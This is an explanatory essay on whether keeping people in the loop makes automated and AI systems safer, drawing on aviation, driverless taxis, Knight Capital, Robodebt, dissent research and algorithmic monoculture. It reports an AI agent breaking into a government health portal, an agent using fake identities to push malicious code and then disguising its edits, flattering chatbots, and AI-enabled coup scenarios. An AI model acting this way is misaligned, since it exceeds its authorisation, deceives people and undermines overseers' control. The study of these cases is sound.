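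Some crews still did not follow the new rule. The Swiss Accident Investigation Board's *Final Report no. 2165* covers a near-collision between an Airbus A319 and a business jet in June 2011. According to a summary that Squawk7777 (2013) posted on a pilots' forum, one crew followed TCAS at first, then obeyed the controller. The aircraft came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally. On some newer airliners, the autopilot can fly the TCAS manoeuvre, so the crew no longer has to choose between two instructions.

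### A machine that drives better than most people

Even with enough time, a person can make the result worse by wrongly overriding the machine, especially if the machine is very good. Driverless taxis provide the most evidence about a machine that seems to do better than most people at a dangerous everyday task.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas:

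| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| With any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| In which any vehicle's airbag opened | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used crash reports that US law requires, published its data and used methods that have passed peer review. At human crash rates, the same mileage would have produced about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death, while Waymo's figures imply about three.

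The size of the advantage depends on which drivers Waymo compares itself with. The human figures include drunk and distracted drivers, and old cars. Waymo cites an insurance study over 25 million miles, which also compared its taxis with cars from model years 2018 to 2021 and found that injury claims were still 90% lower. The human figures for any reported injury also include an estimate for crashes not reported to police. The comparison excludes motorways, cannot adjust for the time of day, and comes from cities with little snow. Waymo has not driven far enough to show a statistically significant difference in deaths alone.

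These figures compare software with human drivers, so they do not show whether a supervisor behind the wheel would make the taxis safer or more dangerous. The records of cars that steer themselves under a driver's supervision are hard to compare with Waymo's. US rules require operators of driverless cars to report even minor collisions, but makers of supervised systems have to report only more serious ones. These makers rarely publish the mileage on each type of road, and many drivers use the systems mainly on motorways. Drivers also take over in difficult situations, so a crash that the driver prevented can look like a success for the software.

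To isolate the supervisor's effect, researchers would have to run the same software on the same streets with and without a supervisor. Waymo's taxis also get some human help. In an unusual situation, a car can send a remote employee a request for information, although the software still does the driving.

### False assurance

Reviewers who catch few errors can make a system more dangerous if other people rely on them. Suppose a company will accept errors in 1% of the decisions that reach its customers. If it believes its reviewers catch 80% of errors, it can release software that errs in 5% of cases (5% × 20% = 1%). If the reviewers actually catch only 20%, errors reach customers in 4% of cases (5% × 80% = 4%). Without reviewers, the company would have had to wait until the software's own error rate fell to 1% before releasing it.

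Uber made a similar assumption before the Tempe crash, relying on the operator to handle emergencies in which its software delayed braking. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road. The article argues that an illusion of human control can be more dangerous than clearly having no human control. It also cites Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the person nearest an automated system takes the blame when the whole system fails.

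This is a good argument for removing a check that does not work, but only if someone then holds the software to the stricter standard. If the company removes its reviewers and keeps software that errs in 5% of cases, its customers are worse off.

### How long it takes to notice

An automated fault continues until somebody stops it, so the damage is roughly

total harm = harm per hour × hours until someone stops it

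The trading company Knight Capital lost a large sum in under an hour, in a failure that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed in an October 2013 order. In July 2012, Knight was installing new order software on eight servers for a programme that the New York Stock Exchange would launch on 1 August. A technician failed to copy the new code to one server, and no colleague checked the work. The new code reused a switch that had once activated an old function, and that function was still present on the server the technician had missed. It was designed to send small orders until they filled a customer's larger one, but a change in 2005 had disconnected the counter that was meant to stop it.

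About an hour and a half before trading opened on 1 August, an internal system began sending staff emails that identified the fault. It sent 97, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff did not usually read such messages. At 9:30 the eighth server began sending orders without stopping. Exchange staff reportedly noticed the abnormal volume within about five minutes and traced it to Knight. Knight's engineers then searched for the cause while the orders continued. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which caused those servers to run the old function too.

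Knight's engineers needed about 45 minutes to stop the orders. By then, the system had made four million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and Knight lost more than $460 million. They could intervene throughout, but they did not understand the fault well enough to stop it quickly, and their first attempt made it worse.

Australia's Robodebt scheme tried for years to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but from July 2015 the scheme estimated this by dividing annual income from tax records by 26. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and was then unemployed for six months would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including while on benefits. Caseworkers had previously treated a mismatch with tax records as a reason to investigate. From 2016, an online system wrote to people and calculated their debts, which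 they had to disprove, sometimes with payslips that were years old.

Recipients noticed the errors first because they knew when they had worked. Their complaints had reached newspapers and the national ombudsman by early 2017. That March, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, the tribunal did not publish the decision, and the scheme continued. The government did not concede the point until November 2019, in a Federal Court case that Victoria Legal Aid had brought for one recipient. That was 32 months after the ruling and more than four years after the scheme began.

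In 2021 a Federal Court judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion in debts from about 433,000 people. The software worked as specified, but the government had chosen an unlawful rule. Automation let it apply that rule to far more people than caseworkers could have investigated.

### The Medicare files

In June 2026, OpenAI was running an AI agent internally without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent was researching medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it failed to obtain non-public data from one Australian agency, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. It got the server to carry out its instructions without a password and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

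| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing old runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address meant for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia, which runs the portal, finds the email in a daily check | 84 |
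| 15 September | Its staff confirm the vulnerability | 88 |

More than half of the delay passed before anyone at OpenAI knew of the incident, and the company took another 29 days to tell the agency. The government's systems had not detected the intrusion either, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised to investigate why.

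OpenAI's review covered billions of runs. One person working nonstop at a minute per run would need about 1,900 years to check a billion, so people could not have approved every run. But software can watch for specific events. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitors its models during tests and that an alarm sounds if they use the internet in an unexpected way. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026), he said this had allowed OpenAI to notify New South Wales of another unauthorised access within 48 hours. In November, the Australian government said it would require AI companies to report such incidents immediately.

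### Checks that need no person in each decision

A hard limit stops a system when a measured quantity passes a fixed value. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions collected, but had not connected it to anything that would stop the orders. The positions reached about $6.65 billion in 45 minutes. If they grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in about one second. An automatic stop at that point would have made the loss trivial instead of ruinous, even if no one understood the fault. But a limit protects only against what its designer thought to measure. A maximum on each debt would not have stopped Robodebt, because the individual debts were not unusually large.

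Staged release gives a new system a small share of the work first, so that a fault does limited damage. Knight had installed its software on a few servers at a time, but the faulty function could not run until the exchange's new programme started, so the staged installation did not expose the fault. Even when a system is in use from the first stage, a rare fault may not appear until much later.

Once a system is in full use, drift monitoring compares its recent inputs, outputs or error rate with those from an earlier period. If screening software suddenly flags twice as many mammograms, an engineer can check whether a clinic has bought new X-ray equipment. But a system that was wrong from its first day may show no drift. Robodebt, for example, applied the same rule throughout. Software can also flag the usual number of patients but pick the wrong ones, and the engineer may not find out until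 the patients are diagnosed, perhaps two years later.

In a sampling audit, experts examine some decisions in detail after they are made. A random sample is good at finding common faults but poor at finding single events. An auditor who examines 1% of an agent's runs has a 1% chance of choosing the one in which it broke into a particular website. Auditors also need to judge decisions against the right standard. An auditor who checked only whether the Robodebt software had divided people's income correctly would have approved every unlawful debt.

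Some decisions can be delayed or undone, which gives these checks more time to work. A bank can hold an unusual payment for a day, and a company can keep the previous version of its software ready. But no one can make a copied file secret again, and reversing a decision may leave much of the harm in place. The Australian government refunded money it had collected under Robodebt, but a royal commission later heard from the families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

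Appeals draw on the people most likely to know that a decision about them is wrong, but they work only if those people can see the error and have the means to contest it. A person who receives a false debt notice has a reason to appeal, but a woman whose cancer the software missed has none, because she receives a reassuring letter. Many people also pay a debt they do not owe because fighting it takes too much time. Even a successful appeal normally corrects only one case. The tribunal's ruling of March 2017 identified the general fault in Robodebt but did not oblige the department to look for it in other cases.

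### Can a second machine replace the person?

Engineers have long used independent redundant systems, such as several flight computers that compare their results. This protects well against broken components, since separate components seldom break at the same moment, but less well against design mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson showed this in 1986 with 27 versions of a program that students at two universities had written separately to the same specification. In a million tests, several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

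Language models have the same weakness. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 of them in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). In one set of test results, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had strongly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Better models may therefore not check each other more reliably.

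The two-check formula shows how much this matters. Suppose one model answers 10% of questions wrongly, and a second model answers the same questions and raises an alarm whenever the answers differ. An error escapes only if the second model makes the same one:

share escaping = (first is wrong) × (second is also wrong, given that the first is) × (they give the same wrong answer)

If the second model also errs on 10% of questions, independently of the first, and picks at random among three wrong answers, the check misses wrong answers on about 0.3% of questions (10% × 10% × 1/3). If it instead errs on half of the questions the first model gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, the share is 3% (10% × 50% × 60%). The figure of one half is an assumption, but with it the check misses nine times as many errors as it would if the models erred independently.

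In practice, one model often reviews another's answer instead of producing its own. Shashwat Goel and colleagues found in 2025 that models acting as judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own, even after allowing for differences in ability. The reviewer may therefore be most likely to accept errors it would have made itself.

A check is more independent if it uses different evidence. A program can test code on cases with known answers, or compare a claimed payment with the bank's records, and neither test relies on another language model's judgment of the work. Shi and colleagues found that people also tend to make different errors from the models. This is a reason to have people examine a sample of the results even where they do not take part in each decision.

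### Which tasks are suitable?

Whether a task suits full automation depends first on whether someone can measure the outcome. People can count how often a car hits something or an aircraft flies into a hill. But if people disagree about what a good decision is, as they may about who should get a hospital bed, nobody can show that the machine decides better.

The surroundings must also be stable enough for past results to predict future ones. The terrain beneath an F-16 rarely changes. City streets change more, so Waymo's record in one city is weaker evidence of how it will perform in another with snow. An agent with access to the whole internet can encounter almost any situation. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, advises people to use such agents only for low-risk tasks and to have a person review and approve their actions. Limiting agents to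 low-risk tasks is probably the more effective measure, because people are poor at reviewing long sequences of actions.

Feedback has to arrive before the harm becomes serious, so faster systems need faster feedback. Five minutes was too slow for Knight, while a monthly report might be enough for software that sorts library books. Someone must also have the duty to act on the feedback, since Robodebt continued for years after the first clear finding against it.

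Finally, errors must be bounded or reversible. A faulty update could affect every taxi in a fleet on the same day, whereas a human driver's mistake affects one car, so even a system that performs very well on average needs a limit on how far a new fault can spread. Designers can often set limits by letting an agent read files but not change them, capping the money it can spend, or delaying a debt notice until the person has had a real chance to answer it. These restrictions make automation slower. When a task cannot tolerate the delay, as when an aircraft is diving towards the ground, testing beforehand has to show that the system is safe without such restrictions.

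## Does keeping people involved preserve disagreement?

Keeping people in a process does not guarantee that they will disagree with the machine, with one another or with their employer. These are different kinds of dissent, and an organisation can lose one while keeping the others.

### Contradiction, variety and refusal

When a reader in the screening clinic sees a tumour on a film that the software left unmarked, her disagreement can correct the error in that one case, provided she stands by her view. But the endoscopists in the bowel study gave up more than a third of their correct objections after seeing the AI's answer.

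Variety means differences in judgement across many deciders, and it can help catch errors without anyone arguing. If 20 clinics read films differently, one may find a woman's cancer that another missed. A clinic can also learn that it finds unusually few cancers by comparing its figures with the others'.

Refusal means declining to carry out an order. A caseworker who believes a debt notice is unlawful may refuse to send it, but under Robodebt the software sent the notices and no caseworker had to agree to each one. Refusal often reveals no error, because everyone involved may already know what is wrong. It is valuable because it stops the order, or at least delays it while whoever gave it looks for someone else to carry it out.

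### Why a sincere dissenter helps

Much of the research on dissent in groups comes from the Berkeley psychologist Charlan Nemeth. In *Dissent as Driving Cognition, Attitudes, and Judgments*, she argues that people tend to concentrate on the majority's position when the majority disagrees with them. They are more likely to consider the question from several sides when only one or two people disagree with them, and this usually leads to better decisions.

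Dissent can help a group even when the dissenter is wrong. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that a majority's power lies in its unanimity, so even a mistaken challenge frees others to think for themselves. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people often went along with a group that gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. They did so far less often if one other member disagreed with the group, even by giving a different wrong answer. A reader who wrongly objects to the software's result might therefore help if her objection leads a colleague to look again and find the real mistake.

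Dissent can also bring out information. In *The dissemination of critical unshared information* (2002), groups with a dissenting minority paid more attention to facts that not everyone had. The results only partly supported the researchers' expectation that these groups would also make better decisions. Groups in which every member began with a different preference did better on both measures than groups with a simple minority.

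Organisations without a dissenter sometimes appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the group, whatever they personally believe. Nemeth and her colleagues compared such advocates with sincere dissenters. According to her account in Spirituality & Health, *how to make the best decisions* (2018), people who faced sincere dissent had more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of further arguments for the view they already held.

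The role itself seems to be part of the problem. In a second experiment, Nemeth's group told some participants that the advocate believed what she was arguing, told others that she did not, and did not tell the rest either way. A sincere dissenter without the role did better than the advocate in all three groups. Nemeth's explanation is that people cannot really argue with someone who is playing a part. An advocate also risks nothing by speaking, so her colleagues have less reason to wonder whether she has noticed something they missed.

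Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) also found that real differences of opinion did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking only for information that supported their preference. But in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey found that groups with both real disagreement and a devil's advocate were less inclined to persist with a losing investment. An advocate may therefore help a group use disagreement that already exists, even if she is a poor substitute for it.

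### An AI that argues with the group

An AI can play devil's advocate at every meeting, whereas an employee who did so might annoy their boss. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) tested an AI that played this role among others. They asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates in an online chat. Each participant had six facts about each candidate, four shared with the whole group and two that nobody else had. Each person's information pointed to a different candidate, so a group could identify the best one only by combining what its members knew.

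In two-thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the conversation without knowing the right answer. It summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members to speak, and suggested an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. In these groups, all three members chose the best candidate 56.5% of the time, compared with 32.6% in groups without the AI.

The devil's advocate may have contributed little to this large improvement. Nearly everyone also received a summary, and the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of the devil's advocate. Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if its vote was unanimous, and groups with the AI were much more likely to vote unanimously and exchanged nearly 60% more messages of agreement. Some of the improvement may therefore come from groups that would otherwise have split two to one in favour of the right candidate. When the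 AI wrote to the whole group, members revealed an average of 2.3 of the six privately held facts about the best candidate, up from 1.7 without the AI. When it wrote to each member privately, the average was 1.9, and the increase could be due to chance.

Disagreeing is harder for someone who has less power than the rest of the group. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied 24 groups, each with one "junior" and three "seniors". In one arrangement, an AI questioned the majority's view after every eight messages, which improved the atmosphere and made people more satisfied. In another, the junior could also send private objections to the AI, which rephrased them and posted them as its own. The researchers designed this arrangement to protect juniors, but juniors felt less safe and less satisfied,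 although they took part more.

An earlier experiment, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), suggests why the simpler arrangement was more popular. One junior participant said the AI's objections made them feel less alone in disagreeing. But participants described the effect on decisions as subtle, and Lee and colleagues measured how people felt and participated, not whether they made better decisions.

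An AI devil's advocate probably shares the main weakness of a human one, since everyone knows it would have objected anyway. It may be more useful for breaking unanimity, so that a person with a sincere objection finds it easier to speak. A designer can undermine this benefit by having the AI present a junior's view as its own, as in the relayed messages, because the seniors then don't know that a colleague holds that view.

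### Chatbots that agree with their users

Most people don't ask their chatbot to argue with them, and many chatbots tend to agree with their users. *Humans-around-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) cites a study in *Science* which found that leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49% more often than other people did. Users preferred and trusted the models that did this, which gives companies a commercial reason to keep their models agreeable.

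This kind of agreement makes people more certain of their own opinions. In the *Science* study, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering chatbot became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to make amends. In 2025, Steve Rathje and colleagues reported that short conversations with agreeable chatbots made people more extreme in their political views and more certain of them, while chatbots that disagreed had the opposite effect.

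An AI's agreeableness can also affect the quality of people's work. In *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration*, Ju and Aral (2025) had 1,258 people design advertisements with an AI whose personality they varied at random. Conscientious people produced advertisements that were 0.29 standard deviations worse when the AI was instructed to be agreeable. In the chat records, the agreeable AI questioned these people slightly less and followed their directions slightly more, which may explain the result. This explanation is tentative because the experiment used a 2024 model and other personality traits had unexpected effects.

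Banks is more worried about what happens between colleagues. A professional who gets a confident answer from software has less reason to ask a colleague, and one used to a flattering chatbot may become less tolerant of criticism. The first effect would remove an opportunity for disagreement even if every professional kept her job and her right to overrule the software. Banks argues for these effects without measuring them, but employers could test the first by counting how often staff consult one another before and after they get the software.

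### Many deciders, one algorithm

Variety in decisions can disappear even if each decision-maker becomes more accurate. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show how this loss of variety can make everyone worse off. In their model, two firms hire one person each, in random order, and each picks the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list. Each firm can use its own recruiters to rank the candidates or buy a ranking from an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same list.

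Suppose there are three candidates and one of them is outstanding. Recruiters rank her first two-thirds of the time and otherwise put her second or third equally often. The algorithm ranks her first 80% of the time and second or third 10% of the time each. A firm's chance of hiring her depends on what the other firm does:

| | Other firm uses its recruiters | Other firm uses the algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
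| This firm uses its recruiters | 46% | 41% |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 54% | 45% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both buy it. But each firm's chance of hiring her then falls slightly, from 46% to 45%.

This happens because a shared list gives the second firm no independent assessment of the candidates. If the algorithm ranks the outstanding candidate last, which happens 10% of the time, neither firm hires her. When both firms use recruiters, the first misses her a third of the time, but the second then has a three-in-four chance of hiring her, so both miss her only 8.3% of the time. That falls to 5%, the lowest rate, when one firm uses the algorithm and the other uses recruiters, because the recruiters, though less accurate, make different errors.

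The loss in this example is small, and it disappears if the algorithm ranks her first more than five times in six. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes from a related model that sharing an algorithm does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, also reject the most common complaint, that a person turned down by one employer's algorithm will be turned down by every other employer. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will go without one, whichever algorithms employers use. They add that discrimination may be easier to detect when all decisions come from one ranking.

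Their reply works for jobs but not for medical diagnoses. When one candidate misses out on a job, another gets it, but no other patient gains when a clinic misses a tumour. If every clinic simply follows the same software, a second opinion won't help a woman whose cancer it misses. The average clinic may be no less accurate than before, so its own accuracy figures would not show this loss.

Hedden and Raghavan accept that a variety of algorithms carries information that a single algorithm lacks. They suggest combining many algorithms into one, which could do at least as well as using them separately. But they doubt this is feasible, because someone would have to keep developing the separate algorithms after everyone had stopped using them on their own.

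### Does AI make people's work more alike?

Firms in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model replace their recruiters, but several experiments suggest that people also become more alike when they only take advice from an AI. In one that Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser published in 2024, about 300 people wrote very short stories, some of them with ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative, but those stories were also more similar to one another.

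Vishakh Padmakumar and He He found that people who wrote essays with a model trained on human feedback produced more similar essays than people who wrote alone. An earlier model without that training had no such effect. The similarity came mainly from the text the model contributed, and the parts people wrote themselves were no less varied.

Designers may be able to restore some variety. Ju and Aral cite a 2026 study by Wan and Kalman in which creative work stopped converging when people used AIs with different personas. But different personas may not help with factual errors, because the same model can make the same mistake in several styles. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes an experiment by Ballestero and colleagues in which language models kept making similar choices even when different choices would have earned them more, while people in the same games chose differently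 from one another.

Stories and essays are also very different from diagnoses. The judgements that Shi and colleagues collected on AI safety tasks are more like diagnoses, and in those tasks AI assistance made panels of people less likely to be right when the AI was wrong.

A standard formula shows how quickly shared errors use up the benefit of having many people. If *n* people estimate the same quantity and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of *r*, then the average of their estimates is only as accurate as the average of

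n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent estimates. For 100 radiologists with a correlation of 0.1, this is about nine. With a correlation of 0.5, it is two. A health service could therefore keep 100 radiologists in the loop, each with full authority to overrule the software, and get little more variety than two independent readers would give it. People can stay involved while variety disappears. To find out whether this is happening, the service would have to record what its radiologists think before they see the software's answer and compare their errors.

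### The argument from refusal

Refusal matters most when the people in charge are the problem. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To seize power or rule unlawfully, leaders need the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers, officials and engineers.
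2. Some of those people may refuse, delay or tell the public, and leaders who expect this are less likely to try.
3. AI systems may become able to do these people's work.
4. Unless someone builds them otherwise, AI systems will do what the people who control them want.
5. Leaders who replace enough people with such systems will therefore no longer need the cooperation of those who might have refused.

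The first two premises describe how institutions work today. The third depends on a forecast, and the fourth on choices that developers and governments have yet to make. The conclusion also requires that AI replace people in posts where their refusal matters. Automating tax forms need not make a coup easier, but replacing the soldiers who guard a parliament would.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) reaches a related conclusion without assuming that anybody plans a coup. It argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step, even without a sudden advance in AI. Governments pay attention to citizens partly because they need them to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. If AI takes over these roles, governments will have less reason to listen, and strikes won't put pressure on employers who don't need the strikers.

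This version is harder to test because it covers whole societies over many years. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Voters and courts could also respond while they still have influence. But the argument identifies a loss that can't be measured by counting human approvals, since a person may still sign every decision after losing the power to refuse.

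### Two people who said no

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to tell his superiors whether an attack was under way. He reported a false alarm, reasoning that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed a launch. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missiles.

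Petrov contradicted a machine by declining to pass on its warning as genuine. He had no authority to launch anything and nobody ordered him to, although people often describe him as the man who refused to start a nuclear war. If he had passed the warning on as genuine, his superiors might have recognised the false alarm themselves. The case shows what a person can contribute when she has independent grounds for doubt, because Petrov knew something about how wars start that the designers had not built into the system.

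In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing AI agents on a hacking exercise that gave them access to the open internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, a program whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several online identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the change.

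Here a person in the loop did what they were there to do, under pressure. The false identities especially matter for research on dissent because an agent that can invent supporters can make a lone objector feel outnumbered. AISI concluded that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, not a technical barrier.

The case has limits as evidence. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and some instructions wrongly led the agents to believe they could not solve the task within its rules. Even so, AISI found unauthorised actions in only 10 of 122 runs. AISI's security staff, not the maintainer, discovered the wider incident, when their monitoring flagged unusual network traffic. The maintainer was also resisting strangers, which is easier than refusing an employer.

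### Do people refuse often enough?

Most people obey most of the time. In Stanley Milgram's best-known experiment, published in 1963, 26 of 40 participants followed instructions from a stranger in a laboratory coat to give what they believed were electric shocks of up to 450 volts. This result may make the second premise of the coup argument look weak.

But refusal can work even when it is rare, as long as an order needs many people. If *n* people must all cooperate and each refuses with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one refuses is

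1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each person has only a 1% chance of refusing, an order that needs 100 people has a 63% chance of meeting at least one refusal. If automation reduces the number to five people, the chance falls to 5%. This calculation overstates the protection where a leader can replace whoever refuses, but it also leaves out that people are more likely to refuse after seeing others do so. In a later version of Milgram's experiment, two actors posing as fellow participants refused to continue, and only 4 of 40 participants then continued to the end.

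The same formula supports the objection that dissent is often mistaken. If each of the 100 people has a 0.1% chance of wrongly refusing a lawful order, someone will refuse about one lawful order in ten. In 2015, Kim Davis, a county clerk in Kentucky, stopped issuing marriage licences after the US Supreme Court ruled that same-sex couples could marry. She was as sincere as Petrov, but a court found that she had no right to refuse. A judge jailed her for several days, and her deputies issued the licences.

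Her case also shows why mistaken refusals are often tolerable. She delayed the licences but did not make the final decision. When courts or colleagues can review a refusal, a mistaken one causes delay, while a justified one may prevent something irreversible. This is a reason to protect refusal where an order could kill people or overturn an election, and to tolerate much less of it where delay is itself dangerous, as it would be if an officer dismissed a real missile attack as a false alarm.

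### Could an AI refuse instead?

Developers can attack the fourth premise directly by training AI systems to refuse, as Davidson and colleagues themselves recommend. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic tells them to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, including Anthropic. A model trained this way could be a better safeguard than people in some respects, because nobody can pressure it by threatening its salary or family.

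Copies of one model do not refuse independently. If one copy accepts an order, the others will probably accept the same wording, whereas if 100 soldiers decide independently and each has a 1% chance of refusing, at least one will probably refuse. A leader who approaches an officer about a coup also risks being reported. With a model he controls, he can try a thousand wordings in private. If none of them works, whoever controls the training can try to remove the refusals, which would take only a few engineers.

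Refusal by AI protects best against abuse when the people who might abuse a system cannot retrain it, and when several systems from different developers have to agree. It would do less to prevent gradual disempowerment, because each order may be lawful and give an AI no reason to refuse.

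## Does a human in the process make an AI system more trustworthy?

Organisations also keep people involved because the public expects it. A human check can raise people's trust in a system without making it safer or more trustworthy. For example, a hospital that tells patients a doctor checks every AI result may win their confidence even if the doctor catches few errors.

### How trust forms

Much of the research on trust in machines builds on a review by Lee and See (2004). *Trust in automation* defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve their goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do, but people can trust a machine too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted a faulty navigation system for at least a day, until the ship ran aground. Some paper-mill operators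 rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

A person's trust in a system can also match its average performance but be wrong in most cases. Suppose screening software is excellent on one type of breast tissue and poor on another. A reader who trusts it moderately on both will follow it too rarely on the first and too often on the second. Lee and See therefore also ask how finely people's trust varies with the system's capability, and whether they trust it differently for particular functions and at particular times or simply trust it as a whole.

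People base their trust in a machine on what it has done, how it works, and what its designers built it for. A new user has no record of its performance and may rely on its stated purpose or on hearsay. In one experiment, false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but a rumour that understated how often they occurred counteracted this.

Once people have some experience with a machine, its worst behaviour tends to influence their trust the most. This can be reasonable. Suppose a user thinks her software is equally likely to have an error rate of 1% or 10%. Seeing one error multiplies the odds of the 10% rate by ten (10% / 1%), while seeing one correct answer lowers them by only about 9% (90% / 99% = 0.91), so she would have to see about 24 correct answers to cancel out one error.

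Trust depends on how predictable a fault is as well as how large it is. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant one, which operators could learn to work around.

After a repair, trust recovers slowly and sometimes incompletely. An operator who has gone back to manual control no longer sees the machine working, so she has little reason to change her mind. When people trust a machine highly, they may check it less, notice fewer of its faults and come to trust it even more. If software errs in 5% of cases and its overseer notices only one error in five, she will think it errs in 1%. Her confidence is then poor evidence that the system is reliable, even though she works with it every day.

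### Accepting an imperfect algorithm

In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even when they had seen the algorithm outperform the human. They called this algorithm aversion. The calculation above cannot fully explain it, because these people knew which forecaster was more accurate.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested a remedy. Participants forecast how real high-school students had ranked in a mathematics test, on a scale of percentiles, and earned more if they were accurate. They could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was wrong by 17.5 points on average. The researchers varied how far people who chose the model could change its forecasts:

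| Changes allowed | Chose the model, first experiment (288 people) | Chose the model, second experiment (816 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Up to 2 points per forecast | – | 68% |
| Up to 5 points per forecast | – | 71% |
| Up to 10 points per forecast | 76% | 71% |
| Any amount, on half the forecasts | 73% | – |

People wanted some control but hardly cared how much. Nearly as many people chose the model when they could adjust its forecasts by two points as when they could adjust them by ten, even though a two-point adjustment could remove at most about a ninth of the model's average error.

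Those who could adjust the model's forecasts also made more accurate forecasts, but mainly because more of them used the model. Their changes often made its forecasts worse. In a third experiment, people made a second round of forecasts after learning how they had done in the first. Those who chose to adjust the model's forecasts by up to ten points were wrong by 17.9 points on average, compared with 20.3 for those who chose to adjust them freely and 24.5 for those who used only their own judgement.

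The participants were mostly students and online workers, and Dietvorst and colleagues say a study of professional forecasters would be especially informative. The effect is also not limited to machines, since being able to make small changes raised the share of people willing to use another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%.

A manager could use this finding to persuade staff to adopt a good model. But token control might make staff equally willing to accept a bad one, which the experiments did not test. An employee's satisfaction with her power to change an AI's output is therefore weak evidence that she has enough power to correct it.

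### What patients and citizens prefer

Patients and citizens usually can't adjust anything, and many of them prefer a human decision-maker. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge offered students a free stress assessment. About 40% signed up if a doctor would make the diagnosis, compared with 26% if a computer would, although the researchers described both as equally accurate. In another experiment, on skin cancer screening, people were as willing to use an AI that advised a doctor as to see a doctor who worked without one, provided the doctor made the final decision.

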